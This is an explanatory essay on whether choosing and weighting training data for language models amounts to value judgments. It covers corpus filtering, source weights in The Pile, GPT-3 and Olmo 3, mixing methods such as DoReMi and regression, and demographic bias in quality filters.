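# Are Training Data Choices for Language Models Value Judgments?

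## What is decided when a training corpus is put together?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of writing that can run to trillions of words and that its developers assemble beforehand, mostly from the public web. The developers decide what goes into the corpus and in what amounts, such as how many court opinions to include relative to web forum threads. Technical papers mostly treat these decisions as engineering, a search for the mixture that yields the most capable model. Another view is that they are value judgments, choices that rest, or would have to rest if anyone defended them, on a view about what is good, important or fair. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, lean towards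 the second view. They cite earlier work on how developers' values can enter a system through the definition of a quality filter, the rule or classifier used to select documents good enough to train on. Judging between the two views requires knowing what developers decide and when.

### How a model learns from its corpus

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a token as the smallest unit of data for a language model. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a single character. Developers measure their corpora in tokens.

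The model is then trained to predict the next token. Given a stretch of text, such as "the jury found the defendant", it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. The procedure does not test whether a sentence is true, fair or well put. The more often a kind of text appears in training, the more of these adjustments it produces.

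Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, produces the base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives. For example, it follows a forum post with more forum posts and a court opinion with more legal prose. Post-training covers everything after that, mainly training on example conversations and on preferences between answers, and it turns the base model into an assistant. The part of post-training that aims to shape the model's conduct and values, rather than skills such as arithmetic, is called alignment training.

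Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models together with their training data. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that building the base model took over 90 percent of the total computing. For the larger of the two model sizes, the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

### From web crawl to corpus

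Developers first decide what to collect. Most start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by three to five billion a month, according to Albalak and colleagues. Olmo 3's developers took 104 of its snapshots, up to the end of 2024, and added academic PDFs, program code, mathematical pages and Wikipedia. Developers also decide whether to respect the wishes of those who own the material. The crawler that fetched the PDFs for Olmo 3 obeyed the instructions that websites post for crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. By contrast, the corpus that Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Pile*, which the open research group EleutherAI released for anyone to train on, included about 100 gigabytes of books from a private file-sharing site. They acknowledged that the site had no authorization from the books' owners.

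The next step, extracting plain text from web pages full of menus, footers and advertising, also involves choices. Gao and colleagues considered several extraction programs, lacked the resources to compare them systematically, and picked one after looking at its output. It discarded more text than the others, which they thought acceptable given how much web text there was. Forums required a further choice, because replies branch and a model needs a single sequence. For Hacker News, a discussion site about technology and startups, they followed each top-level comment downwards and at every fork kept the reply with the most replies of its own, which left remarks that provoked less discussion out of the corpus.

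Developers also choose which languages to include. Olmo 3's developers ran a language classifier over the web pages and kept only those with English text. Gao and colleagues also restricted their web crawl to English, largely for a practical reason: their extraction program worked best on English and did not work on Chinese or Japanese at all. They acknowledged that only 13 percent of the world's population speaks English. Their finished corpus was 97.4 percent English.

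Rule-based filters remove pages that almost nobody would want. In Olmo 3, a blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites, and further rules removed documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Together with the language step, these filters cut the number of documents from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion.

Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the remaining documents, and then near-copies, which made up 23 percent of the rest. This left 9.8 billion documents. A third pass deleted repeated passages within and across documents. Someone has to define "near-copy" and decide which copy to keep (they kept the most recently crawled one). Removing duplicates also takes away the extra weight a text gets from being widely copied on the web. A news agency report that hundreds of papers carried, for example, is reduced to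 one appearance. Ettinger and colleagues mention evidence that heavily copied pages tend to be of higher quality, but they knowingly discarded this signal so that they could choose later what to repeat.

The developers measured the quality of each web page with a classifier trained to score text higher if it resembled reference examples of good writing. For Olmo 3, these examples were mainly conversations with chatbots and answers to questions. A second classifier assigned each page to one of 24 topics. Dividing each topic into 20 quality tiers produced 480 bins of web text, and the developers could include more or less of each.

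Developers sometimes state the principle behind a filter in their documentation. The academic PDFs contained personal information, but a rule based on names or employers would not have worked, because a conference paper and a bank statement can contain the same details. Ettinger and colleagues instead asked whether a type of document was "intended for public dissemination", and removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs on that basis. This is a recognizable ethical rule about privacy, applied between the removal of duplicates and the removal of documents with too many tables.

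### Source weights and passes

What remains is the question of amounts. Albalak and colleagues separate filtering, which gives a document a zero or a one, from mixing, which allows any whole number and usually treats a whole source alike. The central quantity in mixing is the source weight: the share of all training tokens that comes from one source, whatever that source's natural size. If *w* is the weight, *T* the total number of training tokens and *n* the number of tokens in the source, then the number of passes that training makes over the source is

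*e* = *wT* / *n*.

Suppose a training run uses 1,000 billion tokens. The developers have 20 billion tokens of legal text and 300 billion tokens of forum text, and they give each source a weight of 6 percent. Each then supplies 60 billion of the training tokens. For the legal text, *e* = 60/20 = 3, so the model trains on all of it three times. For the forum text, *e* = 60/300 = 0.2, so the model trains on a fifth of it once and never on the rest. Despite the equal weights, a legal token is used, on average, 15 times as often as a forum token.

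The factor of 15 is the ratio of the two sources' sizes, because equal weights favour each token in the smaller source by that ratio. Weights proportional to size would make every token count the same. If the two sources kept their combined 12 percent, legal text would then get 0.75 percent and forums 11.25 percent, and training would make 0.375 passes over each. A developer can treat the two sources equally or the texts in them equally, but not both, and the formula does not determine which to choose.

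The 15 measures exposure, and the effect on the model may well be smaller, because work cited by Ettinger and colleagues shows that repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns. Developers therefore cap the number of passes, which limits how much weight a source can have. If the cap were seven passes over the 20 billion legal tokens, legal text could fill at most 140 billion tokens. That is 14 percent of the run above but only 2.3 percent of a run of 6,000 billion. A small source's share of training shrinks as runs get longer, even if developers value it just as much.

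### The weights of The Pile

The Pile is old by the standards of the field, but few corpora document their sources and weights so plainly. It combined 22 sources. According to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, a later post about its successor, it had 300 billion tokens and was by far the largest pretraining dataset that had been released by its own creators. The table below gives figures for one legal source and three forum-related sources. Each source's natural share is its size divided by the total.

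| Source | Size (GiB) | Natural share | Weight in The Pile | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLaw (US court opinions) | 51.15 | 6.2% | 6.12% | 1.5 |
| Stack Exchange (question-and-answer forums) | 32.20 | 3.9% | 5.13% | 2.0 |
| Hacker News (discussion threads) | 3.90 | 0.5% | 0.62% | 2.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages that Reddit users linked to) | 62.77 | 7.6% | 10.01% | 2.0 |

Gao and colleagues gave a reason for including each source. They took court opinions from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that also offers dockets and data on judges. They used only the opinions because those had plenty of full text, and they noted that all of it was in the public domain. They hoped that Stack Exchange would make models better at answering questions, and they included Hacker News for its "high quality dialogue and debate on niche topics". OpenWebText2 consists of web pages that Reddit users recommended.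 A page needed a combined score of at least three to be included, so Reddit's voters judged quality. Votes also determined what was kept from Stack Exchange, where only the top three answers to each question were included, and only if they had at least three upvotes.

The compilers' stated policy was to increase the weight of academic texts most, because they "felt" that these provided the highest quality, and to increase the weight of small sources so that they would have a noticeable effect. They allowed no source more than three passes and tried to stay at two. Only Wikipedia reached three.

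According to the table, training passes over Stack Exchange twice and over FreeLaw's court opinions one and a half times, so a byte of forum text counts a third more than a byte of a court opinion. Court opinions ended up with almost exactly the share they would have had without any reweighting. Size does not fully explain why they got fewer passes, since OpenWebText2 is larger than FreeLaw and still got two. Gao and colleagues offer no separate reason, and quite possibly nobody thought hard about it.

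The unit of measurement can also change which source ranks as larger. The weights in The Pile are shares of bytes, and by that measure court opinions outweigh Stack Exchange. But Stack Exchange, with its snippets of code, breaks into more tokens per byte than legal prose does. Multiplying the sizes by the token counts that Gao and colleagues report gives roughly 23.8 billion training tokens of Stack Exchange and 21.6 billion of court opinions.

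### The mixture of Olmo 3

According to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), early datasets such as The Pile combined named sources, but the demand for trillions of tokens has since pushed developers towards web crawls, which come with no summary of their contents. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, is about twenty times the size of The Pile, and more than three-quarters of it is web crawl, a single row in the table below. The number of passes over each source is the number of its tokens in the mix divided by the number in the pool.

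| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
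| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

A token from a mathematical web page counts about eight times as much as an average token from the general web. Training on The Pile went through Wikipedia three times, but Wikipedia now gets less than one pass and a weight of 0.04 percent. Within each Common Crawl topic, the developers dropped the pages with the lowest quality scores and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times, and they used only about a third of the available web documents. They set the weights of sources and topics using the test scores of many small trial models, and for web text this procedure strongly favoured science, mathematics and software.

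Neither forums nor law has a row of its own. Both are somewhere inside Common Crawl, and the topic "Crime and Law" is the closest thing to a setting for how much legal text to include. *Olmix* (2026), the paper on the mixing method, reports 170 billion tokens under that topic in the web corpus on which the team first worked out its topic weights, against 219 billion for "Social Life" and 611 billion for "Politics". Forums had no such setting. The classification scheme of Wettig and colleagues sorts pages by topic and by format, including "forum", but the developers of Olmo 3 used only the topics. A thread in which strangers advise a tenant about an eviction and an opinion from a housing court could therefore be assigned the same topic, and after that only the quality score would distinguish them.

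The two categories overlap even when someone builds a corpus by hand. *Pile of Law* (2022) describes a collection of legal text for training models that includes congressional hearings, bar exam outlines, and some 110,000 documents from two Reddit forums on legal advice. So most developers never face a contrast as clean as court opinions against web forums. They have to draw a boundary between two kinds of text before they can weigh one against the other.

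A source may also be left out of pretraining because it is too small. Ettinger and colleagues considered a source for pretraining only if it had enough tokens to affect the model's abilities at that scale, and they kept valuable small sources for later.

"Later" means midtraining, a late, short part of pretraining that uses a smaller and more selected corpus. Some papers, including *OLMo-Detect* (2026), count it as a separate stage between pretraining and post-training. During this phase, the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, falls towards zero. The previous generation of the series was also trained this way, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) credits its specialized late mixture with significant improvements on many benchmarks. For Olmo 3, midtraining covered 100 billion tokens, under 2 percent of the pretraining total, and targeted mathematics, coding,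 question answering, instruction following and reasoning. General web pages fell from 76 percent of the mixture to about 22 percent. Roughly a fifth was mathematics that other language models had generated or rewritten, another fifth was code, and much of the rest was question-and-answer pairs, worked reasoning and sample instructions.

*OLMoE* (2024), the paper on an earlier relative of Olmo 3, reports that adding Reddit data brought no consistent gains, and offers no strong intuition why. Reddit data nevertheless makes up 5.9 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, in a different form. The developers selected forums on academic subjects and had a commercial model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. In a trial, this raised scores on a standard exam-style benchmark by about three points. The rewriting presumably preserves the forums' information,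 but the arguing, joking and confessing in ordinary threads are hard to carry over into a quiz question.

### What closed developers disclose

Closed developers, the companies that offer access to a model without releasing it, disclose much less than this. Outsiders could at least name the sources of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which Gao and colleagues listed as Wikipedia, two datasets of fiction and two web scrapes. By 2024 such disclosure had become less common. *OLMo* (2024), on the first model of the Allen Institute's series, reported that pretraining data often stayed unpublished even for open models, "let alone closed models", and that the documentation often lacked the detail needed to understand the work. Albalak and colleagues found that knowledge about effective data selection had become concentrated in a few organizations, many of which did not share their methods.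 Releasing a model's parameters does not reveal its training data either. In late 2025 Ettinger and colleagues complained that the leading open research on one kind of post-training still built on downloadable models whose pretraining and midtraining data no outsider had seen. Where a company publishes neither *w* nor *n*, outsiders cannot work out how many times its model was trained on the court opinions, or which fifth of the forums it was trained on.

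## How do developers arrive at the weights?

Developers have set source weights by hand, by optimizing them on small models, and by looking for the mixture that scores best on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. The last two overlap, since most current optimizers are designed to improve benchmark scores. All three methods need a target for the weights to achieve, and choosing that target can involve a judgment about what matters, even when the rest of the process is calculation.

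### Weights set by hand

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists GPT-3's data sources and the weight OpenAI gave each one in a training run of 300 billion tokens, as shown below. The natural shares are each source's share of the 499 billion tokens available.

| Source | Natural share | Weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 82.2% | 60% | 0.44 |
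| Books2 | 11.0% | 8% | 0.43 |
| WebText2 | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText2, like The Pile's OpenWebText2, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes the minimum score as a heuristic for whether people found a link interesting or useful. WebText2 held less than 4 percent of the tokens available for training GPT-3 but received 22 percent of the weight. According to the published pass counts, training used a WebText2 token about 6.6 times as often as a Common Crawl token. Reddit users' votes therefore had considerable influence on what GPT-3 learned from, although the users weren't voting for that purpose.

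Brown and colleagues explain that they sampled more often from the datasets "we view as higher-quality", and accepted a little overfitting (learning repeated text too closely) in return. They gave Books1 and Books2 the same weight although Books2 is more than four times as large, so a token from Books1 counted more than four times as much. They describe both only as internet-based collections of books. The developers weighted the data by quality as they saw it, much as The Pile's compilers gave extra weight to what they felt was best, and nobody can check such weights until somebody says what the quality is for.

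Google's developers tuned the weights for the GLaM dataset, which has eight sources, according to the size of each source and the test performance of models trained on it. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) object that tuning on tests can require training thousands of models, and that the weights may fit the particular tests too closely. They instead use two small models to set the weights, without using any tests.

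### DoReMi

The method works with loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single token, loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Averaging over many tokens gives a model's loss on a source. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a small reference model (280 million parameters) on some starting weights, here The Pile's own.
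2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, on batches that draw equally on every source. After each batch, compute each source's excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same tokens, counting negative values as zero.
3. Multiply each source's weight by the exponential of its excess loss, rescale the weights so that they add up to one, and blend in a tiny equal share for every source. Then update the proxy, letting the sources with more weight change it more.
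4. At the end, average the weights over all the steps, discard the proxy, and train the large model on data drawn according to the averages.

Suppose two sources each have a weight of one half, and the proxy's excess loss is 0.20 on one and 0.05 on the other. After one update (leaving out the small equal share), the weights are 53.7 and 46.3 percent. Thousands of such updates push weight towards whichever source the proxy is currently furthest behind on. If *L*ᵢ is the proxy's loss on source *i*, *R*ᵢ the reference model's loss and *w*ᵢ the weight, the objective is

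min over proxies, max over weights, of Σ *w*ᵢ (*L*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ).

The maximum puts all the weight on the source with the largest excess loss, and the proxy is trained to minimise that worst case. Subtracting *R*ᵢ matters because some text is close to random and has a high loss however long training lasts. When Xie and colleagues left out the subtraction and favoured the hardest sources, the resulting weights did not improve on The Pile's defaults for any of the 22 sources.

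The table shows how the method changed the weights of the legal source, the forum-related sources and Pile-CC, The Pile's sample of the general web. The default weights differ from those in The Pile's own documentation because Xie and colleagues measured in tokens, using their own tokenizer.

| Source | Default weight | DoReMi, 280M proxy | DoReMi, 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLaw | 3.86% | 0.43% | 1.48% |
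| Stack Exchange | 9.29% | 1.53% | 4.52% |
| Hacker News | 0.75% | 1.34% | 0.58% |
| OpenWebText2 | 12.47% | 10.19% | 32.89% |
| Pile-CC | 11.21% | 60.57% | 11.99% |

With the smaller proxy, court opinions lost eight-ninths of their weight and Stack Exchange lost five-sixths, while the general web rose to three-fifths of the mixture. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these weights answered 26.6 percent of questions correctly across five tests of question answering and word prediction, compared with 20.0 percent for a model trained on the default weights. The model trained on the new weights also reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

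The large model got better at predicting court opinions even though their share of the training data was cut. Its loss on FreeLaw fell from 1.64 to 1.45. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, so training on other text helps more, and some of what the model learns there carries over. If they are right, a low weight reflects how little of a source a model needs in order to predict it, not how much the source is worth. But the model still trained on far fewer court opinions, which may have effects that loss does not measure.

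The right-hand column shows that a proxy with a billion parameters produced a quite different mixture, which gave the most weight to pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the gain in accuracy shrank to 2.3 points. Xie and colleagues think that the weight-updating procedure works worse on larger proxies and that several different mixtures may be locally optimal. They describe the pattern across the remaining sources as similar. That holds for FreeLaw and Stack Exchange, which lost weight both times, but Hacker News and abstracts of medical papers each gained weight in one run and lost it in the other. The abstracts went from 8.5 percent to 1.1 in the first run and 14.6 in the second.

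DoReMi chooses weights to minimize the worst excess loss over a list of sources. It doesn't use a benchmark, but the weights depend on the list and the reference model. Any source on the list can be the worst case, whatever its size, so splitting Stack Exchange into separate sources by subject could change the weights. Xie and colleagues leave open what should count as a source. Their runs on GLaM show the effect of the reference model. Starting from equal weights, the method gave forums 16 percent. When they trained a new reference model on those weights and ran the method again, forums got 4 percent. A third round changed almost nothing. The weights that Google had tuned on tests gave forums 2 percent.

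### Regression on many small runs

Developers can also train dozens or hundreds of small models, each on a different mixture, and score them. They then fit a statistical model that predicts the score from the weights, and search for the weights with the best predicted score. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that this is a mixture experiment, a standard design in statistics for blends whose proportions must add up to 100%.

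*RegMix* (2024) is the best-known example. According to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, it used 17 sources from The Pile and 512 models of a million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. The trial mixtures varied widely. One had 21.4 percent court opinions and 2.4 percent Stack Exchange, and the next had 8.5 and 20.4 percent. But Hacker News had a weight of zero in seven of eight consecutive trial models listed in the paper, so those trials provide little data on it for a regression.

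RegMix fits its predictions with decision trees. Data mixing laws assume a formula instead. In the version that *Olmix* adapts, the loss on test *i* is

*L*ᵢ(*w*) = *c*ᵢ + exp(*a*ᵢ₁*w*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*w*₂ + …),

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the source weights. The constants come from the trial runs. A negative *a*ᵢ₁ means that more of source 1 lowers the loss on test *i*, so the fitted constants would show, for instance, whether court opinions help a model predict forum posts. The original method used 20 mixtures at each of four model sizes, according to *Chameleon* (2025), the paper on a cheaper competitor.

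Once the curves exist, the developers still have to combine them. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) writes the last step as choosing the source weights that minimize

*v*₁*L*₁(*w*) + *v*₂*L*₂(*w*) + … + *v*ₖ*L*ₖ(*w*),

where *v*ᵢ is the importance of doing well on source *i*. So a method for finding one set of weights requires another set as input. The usual choice, the paper notes, is to make every *v*ᵢ equal. For The Pile, that would make predicting Hacker News threads exactly as important as predicting the general web. Equal importance is easy to state and spares everyone an argument, but the regression provides no evidence for it.

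In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that existing methods, including DoReMi-style ones, amount to minimizing average loss under different assumptions about how loss depends on the data mixture. They traced the methods' inconsistent results to inaccurate estimates of the constants in those assumptions.

Work since then has mostly refined the regression approach. *Olmix*, the method behind Olmo 3, uses trial models with 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens. It recommends at least 3(*m* + 1) trial models for *m* sources or topics, or 75 for the 24 web topics. It fits a separate curve for each of 52 tests of mathematics, coding and common-sense question answering, then chooses the weights with the lowest average predicted score. The score is measured in bits per byte, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer, adjusted for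 the answer's length.

*Olmix* adds two restrictions to the search. The first is a penalty that pulls the mixture towards the topics' natural shares of the web, because the predictions are noisy and extreme mixtures tend to do worse than predicted. The mixture therefore stays close to the web's composition where the evidence is weak. The second is a cap on the number of passes over any topic. When the team loosened the cap, the share of software development rose and that of literature fell. They infer that, under the tight cap, literature got some of its weight because more useful topics were in limited supply. A reader who saw only the final weights could easily mistake that share for a judgment in literature's favour.

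Developers also keep adding and revising sources as they work, and would otherwise have to repeat the trial runs each time. *Olmix* freezes the ratios among the unaffected sources and recomputes only the rest. Over five such changes, this needed 74 percent fewer trial runs and kept 95 percent of the improvement. Because those ratios are frozen, an early decision about two sources can persist through several revisions.

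Other recent papers change how the weights are calculated. *Chameleon* trains a single proxy model, using about a hundredth of the compute that data mixing laws require. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to the formula. *LinMix* (October 2026) still describes the aim of data mixing as finding the weights that maximize the final model's performance on downstream tasks, the tests run after training.

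### Selection by benchmark score

If developers tune the weights to a benchmark, a different benchmark should give different weights. Wettig and colleagues tested this on 200 billion tokens of web text, sorted into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. For each sorting, they trained 512 models of 50 million parameters on different mixtures. They then used RegMix's approach to find the best mixture for each of two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. No category could exceed 6.5 times its natural share. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that tests knowledge of many subjects, and HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

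| Category | Natural share | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Crime & Law | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
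| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, the data mixture chosen to raise MMLU scores nearly doubles the share of text about crime and law, while the one for HellaSwag cuts it by a third. Pages about family, friends and relationships almost disappear from the MMLU mixture but take up a larger share of the HellaSwag one. The HellaSwag mixture also raises adult content from 1.1 to 2.7 percent of the corpus, which few developers would accept however much it improved the score. Coding tests favour software documentation, and of the tests in the study, only Natural Questions, which tests factual question answering, strongly favoured entertainment.

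The differences carry over to larger models. Wettig and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and compared them with a baseline trained on a random sample of the corpus. Choosing topics for MMLU alone raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 32.3 but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 52.7. Targeting both benchmarks and combining the topic and format mixtures raised the average over nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6, so the method improved performance beyond its two targets. The topic mixture alone, however, lowered the score on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, by about two points.

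The last two columns of the table show that developers can change the mixture without setting any weights. The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how educational a language model would rate each page. The DCLM filter scores pages by their resemblance to reference texts, mostly conversations with GPT-4. Both score pages one at a time, but high-scoring pages are more common in some subjects and formats than in others, so keeping the best pages also changes the categories' weights. FineWeb-Edu cuts Social Life to about a quarter of its natural share and roughly halves the share of comment sections, to 4.4 percent. DCLM increases the share of comment sections by half, to 12.4 percent. A developer who chooses between the filters is therefore also choosing how much of this material to include, perhaps without knowing it.

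To measure how much of a filter's benefit comes from this hidden reweighting, Wettig and colleagues copied the category shares that each filter produced and then picked pages at random within the categories. For FineWeb-Edu, this alone produced 84 percent of the average gain in test scores, so the filter helped largely by changing what kinds of page the model trained on. For DCLM the figure was 35 percent, which suggests that its choice of individual pages mattered more. Developers often call a dataset "higher quality" when it yields better benchmark scores, and Wettig and colleagues conclude that quality in this sense depends on which tasks one chooses.

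### Do the results hold at large scale?

All of this assumes that what works for a tiny model works for a large one. More precisely, *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models grow, even if the scores change. *Olmix* tested this by training small models and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.9 for small models with at least 15 million parameters and 0.73 for models with one million. One million is the size reported for RegMix, but *Olmix* found that RegMix's public code builds models closer to 15 million.

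A correlation of 0.9 over widely varied mixtures is enough to tell good mixtures from poor ones, but it is weaker evidence about which mixture is best. *Olmix* found that the mixture with the best predicted score on small models was not the best at a billion parameters, which is why it includes the pull towards natural shares. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) adds that very small trial models are inaccurate for harder skills, such as mathematics and coding, because they have had too little training. Many developers with enough money run mid-sized trials instead.

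Repetition causes a larger error when developers choose weights from short trial runs. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of Wikipedia's best articles, about 117 million tokens, with a large web crawl. In a short trial, Wikipedia can make up half the mixture without much repetition. In a run 16 times as long, the same weight means 16 times as many passes over the articles, and each further pass helps less. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text differed by 85 percentage points between the shortest trial and the full run, so it must have been at most 15 percent in the trial and at least 85 percent in the full run.

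They address this by shrinking the sources along with the run. A trial with a sixteenth of the tokens uses a sixteenth of the Wikipedia articles, which keeps the number of passes the same as in the full run. This cut the error to 0.10, but for their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, it raised the error of the shortest trial from 0.25 to 0.55. Developers can also correct for repetition by extrapolating from several longer trials, but the most accurate version used 94 percent as many tokens as the full run.

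Zhou and colleagues judged mixtures only by how well the resulting model predicted held-out Wikipedia articles or, in a second set of experiments, medical abstracts. They left web text out of the test because its noise can hide differences between mixtures. This is a sensible way to study repetition, but "optimal" here means optimal for predicting the curated source.

Most of these tests use models with no more than around a billion parameters. DoReMi's large model had 8 billion, and *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law* goes up to 55 billion, of which only 1.2 billion are active at a time. Wettig and colleagues say it is uncertain how well their own mixtures transfer across scales. The exact percentages from these methods are best read as reasonable estimates for a given budget, and a developer who moved the share of legal text by a point or two would seldom contradict strong evidence.

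### What the developers measure and what they take as given

The strongest argument for treating source weights as plain engineering is that one mixture sometimes improves on the default for every source. Xie and colleagues' best weights gave the 8-billion-parameter model a lower loss than the default weights on all 22 sources, and a lower loss than the weights from any other size of proxy. Anyone who wants a model to predict these kinds of text has the same reason to choose that mixture, whichever kind they care about most.

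The gains are not always so clear. When Xie and colleagues used proxies as large as the main model, at four sizes from 280 million to a billion parameters, the new weights improved on the defaults for an average of 18 out of 22 sources. Somebody has to decide whether those gains justify the results on the other four. *Chameleon* reports that its weights led to better predictions of books and two web-crawl sources, while weights from data mixing laws did better on scientific papers and program code. The comparison is imperfect because the weights from data mixing laws had been tuned for a different corpus. More trial runs would measure the differences more precisely, but they would not determine how much better at code a model must be to make up for being worse at books.

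The decision to minimize an average is itself open to dispute, because a large gain on one source can offset a loss on another. DoReMi's worst-case rule gives priority to the source that lags furthest behind, and Xie and colleagues argue that this can help minority groups whose text contributes little to the average. Experiments can show how each rule affects the scores, but choosing between the rules requires a view on how to distribute the benefits.

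Even a plain average over benchmarks depends on how developers count them. *Olmix* treats every subject within MMLU and every programming language within its coding tests as a separate task with an equal share of the target. A benchmark split into many parts therefore counts for more than one left whole. Adding ten programming languages to the coding tests would increase coding's share of the target and could lead the optimizer to include more code, even if nobody had decided that code was more important.

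## Whose writing do quality filters keep and discard?

When developers use a quality filter to choose pages from a web crawl, they also choose among writers, because people from different regions, classes and backgrounds write about different things in different ways. Developers seldom intend to favour any of these groups. To learn whose writing the filters keep, researchers have had to run them on text whose authors they know something about.

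### How a filter scores a page

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter for GPT-3 from OpenAI's published description. Their positive examples were 240 million words of reference text, a third each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, an open copy of the web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their negative examples were 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl text. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two apart by the words and pairs of adjacent words on a page. Its score is

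*score* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …))),

where *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on measure how often each word or pair occurs on the page, and training sets the constants. Roughly speaking, a word that is more common in the reference text than in the crawl gets a positive *β* and raises the score. The result lies between 0 and 1, and developers treat it as the probability that the page is of high quality.

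The rebuilt filter correctly distinguished reference text from web crawl in 91.7 percent of its test text. Nobody had marked any page as good or bad, and the random sample of the web used as negative examples must have contained plenty of competent writing. The filter's score therefore measures resemblance to the reference text, so whoever chooses that text decides what counts as "quality".

Developers then use the scores in different ways to choose pages for a corpus. According to *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), the makers of the RedPajama corpus used a cut-off of 0.25, while OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores, so low-scoring pages had some chance of being included. Others keep a fixed share, such as the top tenth.

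The writers of the reference text are unrepresentative of the public. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 percent of the web domains in OpenWebText supplied 75 percent of its documents, with the BBC and *The Guardian* at the top. They cite surveys showing that Reddit's users are mostly young and male, and other research that found women and rural people underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors. They expected a filter trained on such text to give higher scores to people who write like these writers.

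### Newspapers from 1,410 high schools

To test this, Gururangan and colleagues used the websites of US high school newspapers, which have many writers working in the same genre in different places. After dropping schools with fewer than 100 articles, they had 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 from 1,410 schools. They matched each school to census figures for its ZIP code or county and to federal data on the school itself.

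An article's subject made a large difference to its score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, with length and pronouns held constant. Sports articles scored 25 points higher than food articles. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five.

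For the demographic analysis, they averaged the scores of each school's articles and ran a regression over the 968 schools with suitable data. The table lists the statistically significant results, each with the other factors held constant.

| Difference between schools | Change in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All adults in the ZIP code have a bachelor's degree instead of none | +5.9 |
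| Median home value twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

Gururangan and colleagues call the individual effects relatively modest, but they add up. For example, one school might be in a wholly urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees, and another in an 80 percent rural county where 20 percent do. If the first also has four times the home values and four times the students, the coefficients put its average score about 11 points higher. But the regression explains only 14 percent of the variation between schools, so a school's surroundings are a poor guide to how its newspaper will score.

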